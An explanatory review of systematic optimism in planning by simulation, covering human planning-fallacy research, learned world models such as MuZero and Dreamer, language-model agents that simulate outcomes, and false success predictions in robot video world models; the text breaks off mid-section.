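# Systematic biases in planning by internal simulation and their risks for autonomous agents

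## How people and machines plan by imagining outcomes

Planning by internal simulation means predicting the outcomes of several possible actions and comparing them to choose one. People do this when they picture a difficult conversation before starting it, or work out how long a journey will take before deciding when to leave. Some artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions, do it with a learned predictor of what each action would lead to. A planner can then reject a bad option without suffering its consequences, but the choice depends on predictions, and human predictions go wrong in regular ways. For instance, people tend to expect their own tasks to go faster or better than similar past tasks did, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Developers now give agents control of web browsers, code repositories and other tools, so it matters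 whether machine predictions go wrong in the same ways and for the same reasons.

### The procedure in five steps

People and programs plan by imagining outcomes in much the same way. For example, a traveller might have half an hour to catch a train.

1. **Propose candidate actions.** She thinks of the bus, a taxi and walking. An option that never comes to mind cannot win, however good it is.
2. **Predict their consequences.** The bus may come on time and move freely, or it may stick in traffic. Each possible future that may follow an action is a *branch*, and one simulated sequence of actions and predicted consequences is a *rollout*. She judges that the bus would get her there in time on 8 mornings out of 10, the taxi on 19 out of 20, and walking never.
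3. **Value the predicted outcomes.** Catching the train is worth £40 to her. The bus costs £2 and the taxi £15. The bus therefore scores 0.8 × 40 − 2 = £30, the taxi 0.95 × 40 − 15 = £23, and walking nothing.
4. **Choose.** She takes the bus.
5. **Act, and perhaps replan.** At the stop a display announces a long delay. She predicts again from the new situation, the bus falls to the bottom of her list, and she hails a taxi.

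The choice can be wrong even if the arithmetic in the third step and the comparison in the fourth are correct. Suppose the bus actually arrives in time on only 5 mornings out of 10. Its true value is then 0.5 × 40 − 2 = £18, and the taxi was the better choice.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has a standard notation for these ideas. The *state* s is the planner's situation, and the *action* a is what it does there. The *transition model* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the planner takes action a in state s. The traveller's "8 mornings out of 10" is a crude transition model for the bus. The *reward* r is a number that scores each step, like the £40 and the fares. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts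 what happens next from the current situation and an action. The planner uses it in place of the true transition probabilities, which it seldom knows.

Most plans earn their rewards over many steps, and planners usually count later rewards for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The *expected return* of a policy is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the ways the future may unfold when the planner follows π. If every step earned a reward of 1, the sum would come to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers use that figure as the *effective horizon*, a rough count of the steps ahead to which a planner gives appreciable weight. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.

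The *predicted return* is the total reward that the planner expects from a plan, and the *realised return* is the total that the plan actually earns. The *optimism gap* is the average predicted return minus the average realised return. For the traveller, who valued a bus ride at £30 when it was worth £18, the gap is £12.

### Human mental simulation

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people answer many questions about events by running something like a simulation model. A person sets the starting conditions, sometimes fixes an end state to aim for, and lets the imagined events unfold. The person then judges how likely an outcome is by how easily the imagined situation produced it. They compared this with Monte Carlo methods, in which a statistician estimates a probability by running a model many times with random inputs and counting the results. Unlike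 such a count, the ease of imagining an outcome may depend more on how familiar or tidy the story is than on how probable the outcome is.

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example of the simulation heuristic concerns two men who reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. The first learns that his flight left on time, the second that his was late and left five minutes ago. Of the students who read the story, 96 percent expected the second man to be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights and did. It is easier to imagine how the second man could have arrived five minutes earlier than how the first could have arrived thirty minutes earlier.

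Kahneman and Tversky also studied which alternatives people imagine. Students read about a man killed at a crossroads by a drugged driver, and completed the sentence "If only…" on behalf of his family. When the man had taken an unusual route home, 33 answers changed the route, compared with only 8 when he had taken his usual route but left work early. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mostly alter a story by restoring what is normal, which they called a "downhill" change, and seldom by inserting a surprise.

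Kahneman and Tversky then extended the idea to plans. It can be sensible to expect each step of a plan to go as intended even when the chance that at least one will fail is high. Ten steps that each have an independent 95 percent chance of success will all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. A planner who judges the whole plan by how smoothly the imagined story runs will miss this. In 1981 this was still a hypothesis. Their experiments concerned regret about the past, and they noted that research on the resulting biases was lacking.

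*Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* (Deng, Kellen and Hotaling, 2026) provides more direct evidence on looking ahead. It gives the example of an office worker deciding whether to ask for a pay rise. If her boss agrees, she must choose between company stock and higher wages; if not, between a new job and the old one. To judge whether to ask, she has to simulate both her boss's answer and her own later decision. In the experiment, 50 participants played decision trees with this structure for points. In the fuller version of the trees, they made the best final choice 96 percent of the time, but the best first choice only 44 percent of the time.

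Deng and colleagues explained these choices with a model in which a person repeatedly imagines a path for each option, compares the two results, and stops once the running difference passes a threshold. The version that best fit 52 percent of participants assumes that they simulated their own future choices, while the version that best fit the rest assumes that they treated the future choice as a coin toss. Many participants also seemed to sample the larger payoff more often than its true odds when planning ahead. The four versions that the team compared in detail all assume mental simulation, so the fit is weak evidence that people simulate at all. The team did test one rival model, in which people work backwards from the end of the tree as an ideal planner would, but it was not the best fit for any participant.

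### Learned world models

In machine learning, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) presented Dyna, a class of programs that work alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. In a navigation task, a Dyna program learned by trial and error, built a model of where its moves led, and planned routes with that model while still improving it. Later systems replaced Dyna's simple model with neural networks, which they use either to search when they must make a decision or to train a policy beforehand.

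*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a program built to play board games and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. From an internal state and a candidate move, its network predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state, and estimates the value of everything that follows. A tree search repeats this step along many lines of play, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. The network is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves correctly, so its internal state need not resemble the real board. This version predicts a single future for each action, so it does not represent chance.

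In Go, MuZero planned as well with its learned model as with a perfect simulator, even in 10-second searches, which were about a hundred times longer than those it trained on. In Atari games, more search stopped helping much after around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model. If they are right, searching longer did not make up for the model's wrong predictions.

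Dreamer runs its simulations in advance, during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which has three networks: a world model that predicts outcomes, a critic that estimates their value, and an actor that picks actions. Starting from recorded situations, the world model and the actor generate 16-step rollouts, and the training algorithm adjusts the actor to raise the return that these rollouts predict. When Dreamer acts in its actual environment, the actor picks actions without looking ahead. An error in the world model can therefore affect behaviour through what the actor learned in training, and there is no rollout to inspect when Dreamer acts.

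Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If rewards arrived evenly, the 16 simulated steps would account for less than 5 percent of the discounted total. The critic estimates the rest, so much of such a system's apparent foresight comes from learned value estimates rather than simulated events.

Current agents use world models both for training and for choosing actions. Dreamer 4, the subject of *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone, practising only inside its world model. *Second Thoughts* (2026) contrasts the Dreamer family with PlaNet and TD-MPC2, which search through predicted futures when choosing an action, and notes that some hybrids use a trained actor to guide the search.

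### Language models that write out what an action would do

A large language model can act as a simulator by describing in words what would happen next. When it does this as part of its own reasoning, the description is a *chain-of-thought rollout*. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) formalizes the simulator as a model that receives a description of the environment, the history so far and a proposed action, and predicts the next observation. An observation can leave out part of the environment's state. For example, deleting a file changes a computer even when the screen doesn't show it, so a model that predicts screens may lose track of the change.

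Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, surveyed such systems and named their common pattern "propose–simulate–score", which covers the first four of the five steps. They also described many language-model agents as still "largely reactive", meaning they go from the current observation to the next action without explicit prediction. More recent work adds this prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, websites and Android phones. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), one model both proposes actions and predicts the resulting observations.

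Agents that have a simulator may not use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle text and images, up to GPT-5, try out actions in a simulator before committing to them. In the game and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment itself, so its predictions were accurate. Yet most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some called it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and agents misused about 15 percent of the predicted rollouts. These models are no longer the newest, but the result distinguishes the accuracy of a prediction from how well the planner uses it, which a success rate combines.

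Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested simulations that the agent's own model wrote. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which software can compute the best action exactly. In one case, an agent running on the small model Llama-8B is at a rubbish bin where it has just seen the CD it needs. The model rates each action from 1 to 9. It gives 7.34 to taking the CD, which is correct, and 6.82 to going to the bin, which is useless because the agent is already there. The model then predicts that going to the bin would reveal the CD, and the useless action's rating rises to 7.47, overtaking the correct one. When the true result, "Nothing happens", replaces this prediction, the rating drops to 5.04.

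Across 1,590 decisions in a household game, giving three models the true outcomes improved their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while their own simulations changed it by at most 1.2 points. Over whole games, however, writing its own simulations raised the success rate of the larger Qwen-27B from 81.3 to 90.3 percent. Notes that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier at each place produced two thirds of that gain. A planner can therefore perform better with simulation even when most of the simulated events are wrong, so a higher success rate is poor evidence that its predictions are accurate. The experiment tested only one game and one step of lookahead, and longer simulations may give different results.

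### Bias, noise and what counts as a shared error

A *bias* is a systematic error, which leans the same way across many cases, while *noise* is random error that scatters in both directions and averages out. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the example that people judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, so they often overestimate distances in poor visibility. For repeated predictions of the same quantity, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise.

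Random error and systematic bias call for different remedies. If the traveller's estimates for the bus scatter around the true 50 percent, averaging several of them helps, but if she always imagines light traffic, twenty more rollouts will only make her surer of the wrong answer. Deng and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by showing participants the same underlying tree four times in disguise. A participant who makes the same inferior choice each time probably has a faulty strategy, while one whose answers change is making random slips. In the fuller trees, they estimated the slip rate at 22 percent in the first half of the session and 15 percent in the second. Repeated trials on the same decision can also separate the two kinds of error in a machine.

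Choosing between options can also turn random errors in estimates into bias. At her prices, the traveller takes the bus only when she puts its chances above 62.5 percent. If the true chance is 50 percent and her estimates scatter around it, she takes the bus only on mornings when she has guessed too high. In machines, the same selection contributes to model exploitation, in which a planner prefers a plan because the world model is wrong about it.

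We can conclude that a machine shares a human bias only if its predictions show the same pattern of error when compared with what really happens. A similar design is not enough evidence. The decision at the rubbish bin looks like wishful thinking, but one decision cannot show a tendency. Even a reliable pattern would not establish its cause. A person may predict success because she wants it, or because success is easier to picture. A language model may describe an arrival because in most text, people who set out for a place reach it.

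An experimenter can tell such explanations apart by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the error changes too. If the model predicts success just as often for futile actions unrelated to its goal, the goal is not causing the error. The right fix depends on the cause, since adding examples of failed actions to the training data might correct a habit learned from text but would do little about a tendency to favour whatever outcome the task rewards.

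## Why people expect their own plans to go well

Psychologists have tried to separate the possible causes of one human bias, the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky, who named it in 1979, stressed that people stay confident in their own plan even when they know most similar projects ran late. A student may admit that she handed in her last five essays later than planned and still feel sure she will finish the sixth by Tuesday.

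Kahneman and Tversky argued that people are too optimistic about their plans because they take the *inside view*, working out how the task at hand will unfold. Taking the *outside view* means asking how long similar tasks took and assuming that this one will be much like them. A planner that uses internal simulation takes the inside view unless it also corrects its predictions against a record of past results.

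### How late people finish

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predicted with actual completion times in several studies of university students. The first involved 37 students close to finishing an honours thesis. In the next two, students picked their own tasks, such as writing an essay, cleaning a flat or mending a bicycle. In the fourth, the researchers assigned everyone the same one-hour computer tutorial, and the computer recorded when they completed it.

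| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic project due to be done that week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other personal project | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School assignment, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour tutorial, no special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The average times leave out tasks that students had not finished when the records closed, so they probably understate the bias. The last column counts those tasks as late.

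The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". Their average answer was 48.6 days, a week less than the theses actually took, and fewer than half of them met even that date. In the second study, students were on average 74 percent certain of finishing their academic project on time, but only 37 percent did.

Students who expected to take longer on their thesis did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their forecasts therefore distinguished slow theses from quick ones (good discrimination), but about 70 percent of the students predicted too early a date (poor calibration).

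A task can run months late but only a little early. If a "best estimate" means the most likely date, the average finish will therefore come later than the estimate even if the forecaster has made no error. The same three psychologists later avoided this problem by asking students for dates they thought they had a 50, 75 and 99 percent chance of meeting. Only 13, 19 and 45 percent of them finished by those dates. Skewed delays cannot explain why more than half of the students missed a date they were 99 percent sure of meeting.

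### What they think about while predicting

In the third study, students said aloud whatever came to mind as they made their predictions. Buehler and colleagues sorted the remarks from 67 usable recordings. On average, 71 percent of a student's remarks described how the work would proceed, 7 percent were about past experience, mostly successes, and 3 percent mentioned something that might go wrong. One student talked through a free morning, afternoon classes and then fieldwork, and concluded that the assignment would be done by about seven o'clock.

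Most of the students could describe an occasion when they had missed their own estimate, but they attributed it to causes that were more temporary and more specific to the task than those they gave for a friend's lateness. A planner who blames last month's delay on a broken printer has no reason to allow for delay this month. This evidence is weaker than the completion times, because the students chose which failure to describe and may have picked exceptional ones.

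People also don't say aloud everything that shapes their forecasts. The students' predictions correlated strongly with their deadlines (0.87), yet only 15 percent of their remarks mentioned a deadline. Those who mentioned past experience were not reliably more accurate, though there were too few of them for a good test.

People are less optimistic about other people's plans than about their own. For the fifth study, 123 new students each read about one of the 41 tutorial students in the table's last row and predicted when that person would finish. The tutorial students had predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, but only 2 percent of the tutorial students mentioned their own. Observers also thought of possible obstacles about four times as often.

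However, the observers were no more accurate. They were too pessimistic by 1.7 days, while the tutorial students were too optimistic by 1.3. Observers who saw only the person's optimistic plans, with no past record, still predicted 8.0 days, so the record accounts for little of the difference. Buehler and colleagues suggest that observers judge whether a plan is credible, whereas the person who has to do the work is occupied with making it.

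### Why the likeliest story is a poor forecast

A planner can judge every step correctly and still overestimate the chance that the whole plan will succeed. In the earlier example, ten independent steps each have a 95 percent chance of success, so all ten succeed only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Yet success is 19 times as likely as failure at each step, and complete success is far more likely than any other single sequence of outcomes. For example, the chance that only the fourth step fails is about 3 percent (0.05 × 0.95⁹).

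A planner who imagines the one most probable future will therefore picture every step succeeding. Using that picture as the forecast is a mistake, because there are 1,023 ways for at least one of the ten steps to fail. Each is too unlikely to seem worth imagining, but together they have a 40 percent chance of happening. With 14 steps, complete success is still the most likely single outcome, but it happens less than half the time.

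Time estimates have the same problem. If a step takes one day when it goes well and four when it does not, the most likely duration of the ten-step plan is 10 days, but the average is 11.5. The 60 percent figure assumes that the steps fail independently. If one illness would stop all ten steps, the chance of complete success could be as high as 95 percent, and if no two steps ever failed together, it would be 50 percent.

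The Behavioural Insights Team's *A review of optimism bias, planning fallacy, sunk cost bias and groupthink* (2017), written for Britain's Department for Transport, lists this neglect of cumulative risk among the causes of optimistic project plans. The arithmetic doesn't depend on human psychology, so any planner that generates the most likely continuation and treats it as a forecast will make the same error. That could include a language model predicting its own success.

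### Pessimistic scenarios that people write and then ignore

*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments that prompted people to imagine failures. This should remove their optimism if they were optimistic only because failures never came to mind.

In the first, 78 students described how they would complete a real assignment. Some wrote a realistic account, some a best case and some a worst case. Outside raters scored the realistic accounts 7.4 out of 10 for optimism, close to the best cases at 8.5 and far from the worst cases at 2.7. The worst cases averaged nearly six problems each, and the realistic accounts averaged less than one.

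The students who wrote worst cases estimated that they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline if their story came true. They then predicted that they would really finish 1.4 days before it, about the same as everyone else. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline. None of them had expected to miss it, but 20 percent did.

Students also disregarded milder pessimistic accounts, which suggests that they did not ignore the worst cases only because those were far-fetched. In the second experiment, students wrote one account, then a second on the assumption that the first had not come true, and then a third. The later accounts were gloomier without being extreme, but only the first was related to the students' final predictions. In the third experiment, students still disregarded the worst case when they wrote it before the best case. In both experiments, the pessimistic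 accounts would have given more accurate dates on average than the optimistic ones students relied on.

The last two experiments separated how pessimistic a story was from how plausible it was. About five weeks before the Canadian tax deadline, 98 students wrote a story about completing their own tax return, then predicted when they would actually send it. After writing a plausible optimistic story, students predicted 19 days before the deadline, compared with 12 days after an implausible one. After pessimistic stories, they predicted 14 to 16 days, with no reliable difference between plausible and implausible stories. Another 98 students then each read one of the stories and predicted when its writer would finish. They predicted 22 days before the deadline after reading an optimistic story and 6 days after reading a pessimistic one.

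Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that the writers disregarded bad scenarios because they wanted to finish early. Wishful thinking fits the results, but the writers may also have disregarded these scenarios because they knew far more about their own lives than they could learn from one made-up story, while the readers had little else to go on. This difference in knowledge would not explain why plausibility mattered only for the optimistic stories, but that result was barely statistically significant. The readers were open to the stories, but they also predicted poorly. Those who read optimistic stories predicted a date about nine days too early, and those who read pessimistic ones predicted a date about seven days too late.

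### Memory, motivation and strategy

The explanations so far assume that people have a useful record of the past but neglect it. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld instead start from the idea that people consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. If so, people should not underestimate how long a new task will take.

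An experiment with origami supports this. Students who had only read the instructions for folding three paper rabbits predicted a median of 20 minutes and took 11. Others folded the rabbits first and then estimated that they had taken 10 minutes, when they had taken 13.5. In a larger experiment with 544 students, those who had practised on nine rabbits underestimated the most, both when remembering the task and when predicting it. Practice still made their predictions more accurate than those of beginners, though more of their errors were underestimates.

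Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because people predict two kinds of time. *Performance time* is how long a person spends working on a task, and *completion time* is when the task is finished, including any interruptions and postponements. The origami experiments measured performance time in a quiet room. The tutorial in Buehler and colleagues' fourth study took only about an hour of work, so remembering such work as shorter than it was could hardly make a predicted date wrong by more than a day. The students' memories of their punctuality were not flattering either, since they recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline but finished the tutorial several days before it.

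There is some direct evidence that wanting to finish early makes people's predictions more optimistic. People who expected a tax refund predicted that they would complete their return sooner than people who did not, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Misremembering how long tax forms take would not explain the difference, since it would not depend on the refund. It is less clear whether people also make optimistic predictions to impress whoever is asking. In their second study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check their predictions, and these students were no less optimistic than the others. But in a later experiment by other researchers, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias.

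Promoters of large public projects may also understate costs deliberately. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an analysis of 258 transport projects around the world, in which costs exceeded estimates by 28 percent on average. The overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, and his colleagues argued in 2002 that honest error could not account for these figures. Honest estimates should err in both directions, and forecasters should have learned from their errors, but the underestimates had persisted for some 70 years. They concluded that promoters understate costs to get their projects approved.

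Their argument is strong evidence against random error as the cause, but weaker evidence against honest optimism. The students studied by Buehler and colleagues also erred in one direction and failed to learn from it, although they had no budget to win. Choosing between proposals adds to the overruns, because an authority that picks the project with the lowest estimate will tend to pick one whose cost has been underestimated. Investigators cannot tell from the overruns alone how much each cause contributed. They would also need to know what the promoters privately believed when they submitted their figures.

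### Whether people learn more from good news

People may stay optimistic despite experience because they take less notice of bad news than of good. In a 2011 study by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan, participants estimated their own chances of misfortunes such as burglary or serious illness, saw the average rate for people like them, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

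Punit Shah and colleagues disputed this in 2016, in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*. Suppose that two people guess their own risk of burglary, one at 40 percent and the other at 20 percent, and then learn that the average is 30 percent. Both guesses are equally far from the average, but the two people should not necessarily revise them by the same amount. The second may know that she lives in a safe street, and the correct revision depends on such knowledge as well as on how far the guess was from the average. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, agents that followed the rules of probability exactly still appeared to favour good news. Once the researchers took account of this, their five experiments with people gave no evidence of optimistic updating.

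Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests that still showed a preference for good news, and the dispute remains open. The evidence for the planning fallacy does not depend on the outcome, because researchers compare people's predictions with when they actually finish, which requires no theory of how much people should have changed their minds. But the dispute does weaken one explanation of why the fallacy persists.

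### What makes forecasts better

The outside view can correct these predictions, but reminding people of the past is not enough. In the tutorial study, Buehler and colleagues asked one group to report how close to deadlines they usually finished, and to keep this in mind while predicting. They still finished a day later than they predicted, compared with 1.3 days later in the group without special instructions. A third group also worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. This group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, and 60 percent finished by their predicted time, compared with 29 percent of the group without special instructions.

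Individual forecasts did not become more accurate, though. The average miss, counting early and late alike, was 1.9 days in this third group and 1.8 in the group without instructions. The exercise removed the overall bias by making some students too pessimistic, so that their errors cancelled those of the students who were still too optimistic. A manager could use such forecasts to budget for a hundred tasks together, but not to tell which of them will be late.

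Accurate records of how long past tasks took can improve predictions. When Roy and colleagues told students how long they had actually taken on an earlier task of counting paper or writing an essay, the students predicted the time for the next one more accurately. The method needs a timed record of similar work, which few people keep.

Governments apply the outside view to large projects through *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project within it. In 2004, the engineering firm Arup used the method to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh, then estimated at £320 million. From past projects, Arup calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80 percent chance. It warned that both figures were probably too low, because the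 method's adjustments were meant for projects at a later stage. The trams began running in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices, well above both figures.

One project cannot show whether the method works, because a budget with an 80 percent chance of being sufficient should still fall short one time in five. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite tests on large construction projects in which the method reduced overruns. Those results do not show that forecasters became better at telling good projects from bad ones, because bigger budgets alone would reduce overruns. People can also disagree about which class to use. Someone writing a psychology textbook could compare it with all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks, and might get three different answers.

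The simplest remedy that tries to improve the plan itself is to divide a task into parts, so that the planner notices steps she would have left out. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that this reduced the bias, but Wiese and colleagues list other experiments in which similar methods failed. Dividing a task seems to help less when the task has few parts, when the parts are easy or when the work is far in the future. Asking for a detailed plan can even increase optimism. A longer list of steps corrects for forgotten work, but the planner may still imagine each step going well.

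In a *premortem*, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported in 2010 that this lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. The experiment did not compare forecasts with results, so it does not show whether people had been too confident. In Newby-Clark and colleagues' study, students who wrote worst-case scenarios alone about their own work did not change their predictions. A premortem may work better because colleagues supply some of the reasons for failure, and observers think of obstacles more readily than people planning their own work.

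Backward planning starts from the finished task and works back to the present. Wiese and colleagues first tested it on 232 students who imagined getting ready for a date at 8 p.m. Backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 minutes for forward planners and 45 for those who planned in any order. For an imagined essay, backward planners expected to finish 2.3 days before the deadline, compared with 3.4 days for forward planners and 3.8 for those who planned in any order. For real projects that students chose themselves, the figures were 2.8, 3.9 and 4.0 days, in the same order. A fourth study recorded when people actually finished, and found that backward planners underestimated their completion times by less.

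It is unclear why backward planning leads people to predict later dates. It did not change how many hours of work they expected, so it seems to affect how much time they allow for delays. In the first two studies, backward planners reported expecting more difficulty than the others did. With real projects they did not, but they still predicted later dates.

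## World models that predict success when the action fails

World models for robots can also predict success for an action that fails, an error called a *false success prediction*. For example, when a gripper closes beside a cup and misses it, many current models generate a video in which the cup rises with the gripper instead of staying on the table. If a good grasp and a missed grasp both appear to lift the cup, a planner that compares their predicted results has no basis for choosing the good one. A policy trained on such videos may learn the missed grasp.

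Researchers mostly attribute these false predictions of success to the training data. Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, and the people who compile them often leave out failed attempts. Such datasets contain thousands of examples of a robot lifting a cup but almost none of a robot trying to lift one and failing.

### How a model can fit its data without using the action

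Suppose every recording of a cup on a table shows the robot grasping it correctly. Two rules would predict all of these recordings. One is that the cup rises if the gripper holds it. The other is that a cup in this kind of scene ends up in the air whatever the robot does. Training only checks predictions against the recordings, so it does not favor the first rule.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of this. Let x be the situation, a the action and y the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose that the dataset contains only one action for each situation, so that a = π(x) for some rule π. Take any model f(x, a) that uses both the situation and the action, and define a second model that uses only the situation:

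h(x) = f(x, π(x))

On every recorded example, h and f make the same prediction, so they have the same training error. But h predicts the same outcome for every action a planner might propose.

The proof holds even when recorded actions fail. If the dataset includes failures but only one action per situation, a model can learn which situations tend to end badly without learning what a different action would have done. For example, it might learn that attempts to lift a wet bottle fail, but not that a firmer grip would have worked.

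Recording two actions with different outcomes in the same situation changes this. A common training penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that ignores the action must give the same success probability p to both, so its total penalty for the pair is

−log p − log(1 − p)

This penalty is lowest when p is one half, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model that tells the two actions apart can bring the penalty close to zero, so training on such pairs favours models that use the action.

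Xu and colleagues point out that their proof shows only that a model *could* ignore the action and still fit the data. A neural network might learn how grasping works from small variations across many similar scenes, and apply what it learned to an action it was never trained on.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest how a model might behave if it learns a little about the action, but not enough. They split its prediction into two factors:

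p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) × p_residual(v | o, a)

Here v is the predicted video, o the opening image and a the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is a *success prior*, which describes how such scenes usually turn out. The second adjusts this for the action. Suppose the scene alone favours a lifted cup by 19 to 1, but the grasp misses and the action term favours a cup left behind by 4 to 1. The combined odds still favour a lifted cup by 19 to 4, a probability of about 83 percent. The model would therefore usually generate a success, even though its prediction takes the missed grasp into account.

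Any prediction that depends on a scene and an action can be split this way, so the formula alone explains nothing. The hypothesis is that the action term is too weak because the data contain few failures. A strong prior does little harm while a robot repeats the kind of action in its demonstrations, but it does more in planning, where many candidate actions may be bad.

### Twelve models and six ways to fail

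MiraBench is a set of tests for this and other errors in robot world models. Yang and colleagues define *optimism bias* as the share of predicted videos that show success when the action would really fail:

OB = E[ Y(v̂) | Y(v*) = 0 ]

The predicted video is v̂, what actually happens is v*, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always predicts success scores 1.

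The researchers start from a successful movement and keep the opening image fixed. They then change the movement in one of six ways that should make it fail:

- **Weak grip:** they halve the hand commands from 40 percent of the way through the movement.
- **Early release:** they cut the hand commands to 2 percent while the robot is carrying the object.
- **Slip while carrying:** they shift the hand's movements earlier, so that it opens before the arm arrives.
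- **Unsteady contact:** they add a shaking motion to both arms around the time of the grasp.
- **Tilted wrist:** they turn the wrist joints by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees.
- **Overshoot:** they enlarge the arm's approach by 30 percent, so that it passes the object.

Some of the 12 model configurations take motor commands as input. For the others, which take text, the researchers describe the same failures in words, such as a robot trying to lift an apple with only 0.1 newtons of grip force. The table lists each model's optimism bias and how often it showed the task completed when the action was normal. "2B" and "14B" are model sizes in billions of parameters, and "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot.

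| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14% | 51.3% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18% | 87.2% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68% | 82.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54% | 84.6% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76% | 69.2% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58% | 12.8% |
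| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92% | 43.6% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 43.6% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 53.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 64.1% |

Nine of the 12 models have an optimism bias above 50 percent. Kling completed every normal task but still has a bias of 64 percent, so doing well on normal actions does not prevent the bias. Larger models did no better than smaller ones of the same family. The extra GR-1 training raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion of normal tasks from 14 to 92 percent, but it also raised the model's bias from 51 to 77 percent. This fits the success-prior hypothesis, although the larger DreamDojo model's bias stayed at 87 percent.

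Cosmos-GR1 14B was less biased with text than with commands. The text may be an easier test, because it often states that something goes wrong. A planner considering a clumsy grasp would not usually have the information to describe it as clumsy.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, partly because of how Yang and colleagues scored the videos. An automated judge compared late frames from the normal and altered predictions and counted a bias if the object ended up in nearly the same place. But a model that fails at the normal task can also produce matching videos. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18 percent of normal tasks, so most of its 87 percent bias rate probably reflects insensitivity to the action rather than predicted success. The judge agreed with human labels in 88 percent of cases overall, but it detected only a third of the Happy Horse videos that people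 marked as biased, so that model's true bias may be higher than the table shows.

Yang and colleagues also assumed that the altered movements would fail, without carrying them out. Xu and colleagues altered movements in the same six ways, at a range of strengths, and ran them in a different simulator, where 1,196 out of 1,680 still succeeded. If some of MiraBench's altered movements would also have succeeded, predicting success for them was not an error.

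### Testing two actions from the same starting point

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by running every altered action and recording whether it worked. Their main experiment used Cosmos Policy, a robot model that predicts future images and gives each action a *value*, a score for how well it is likely to turn out. They tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

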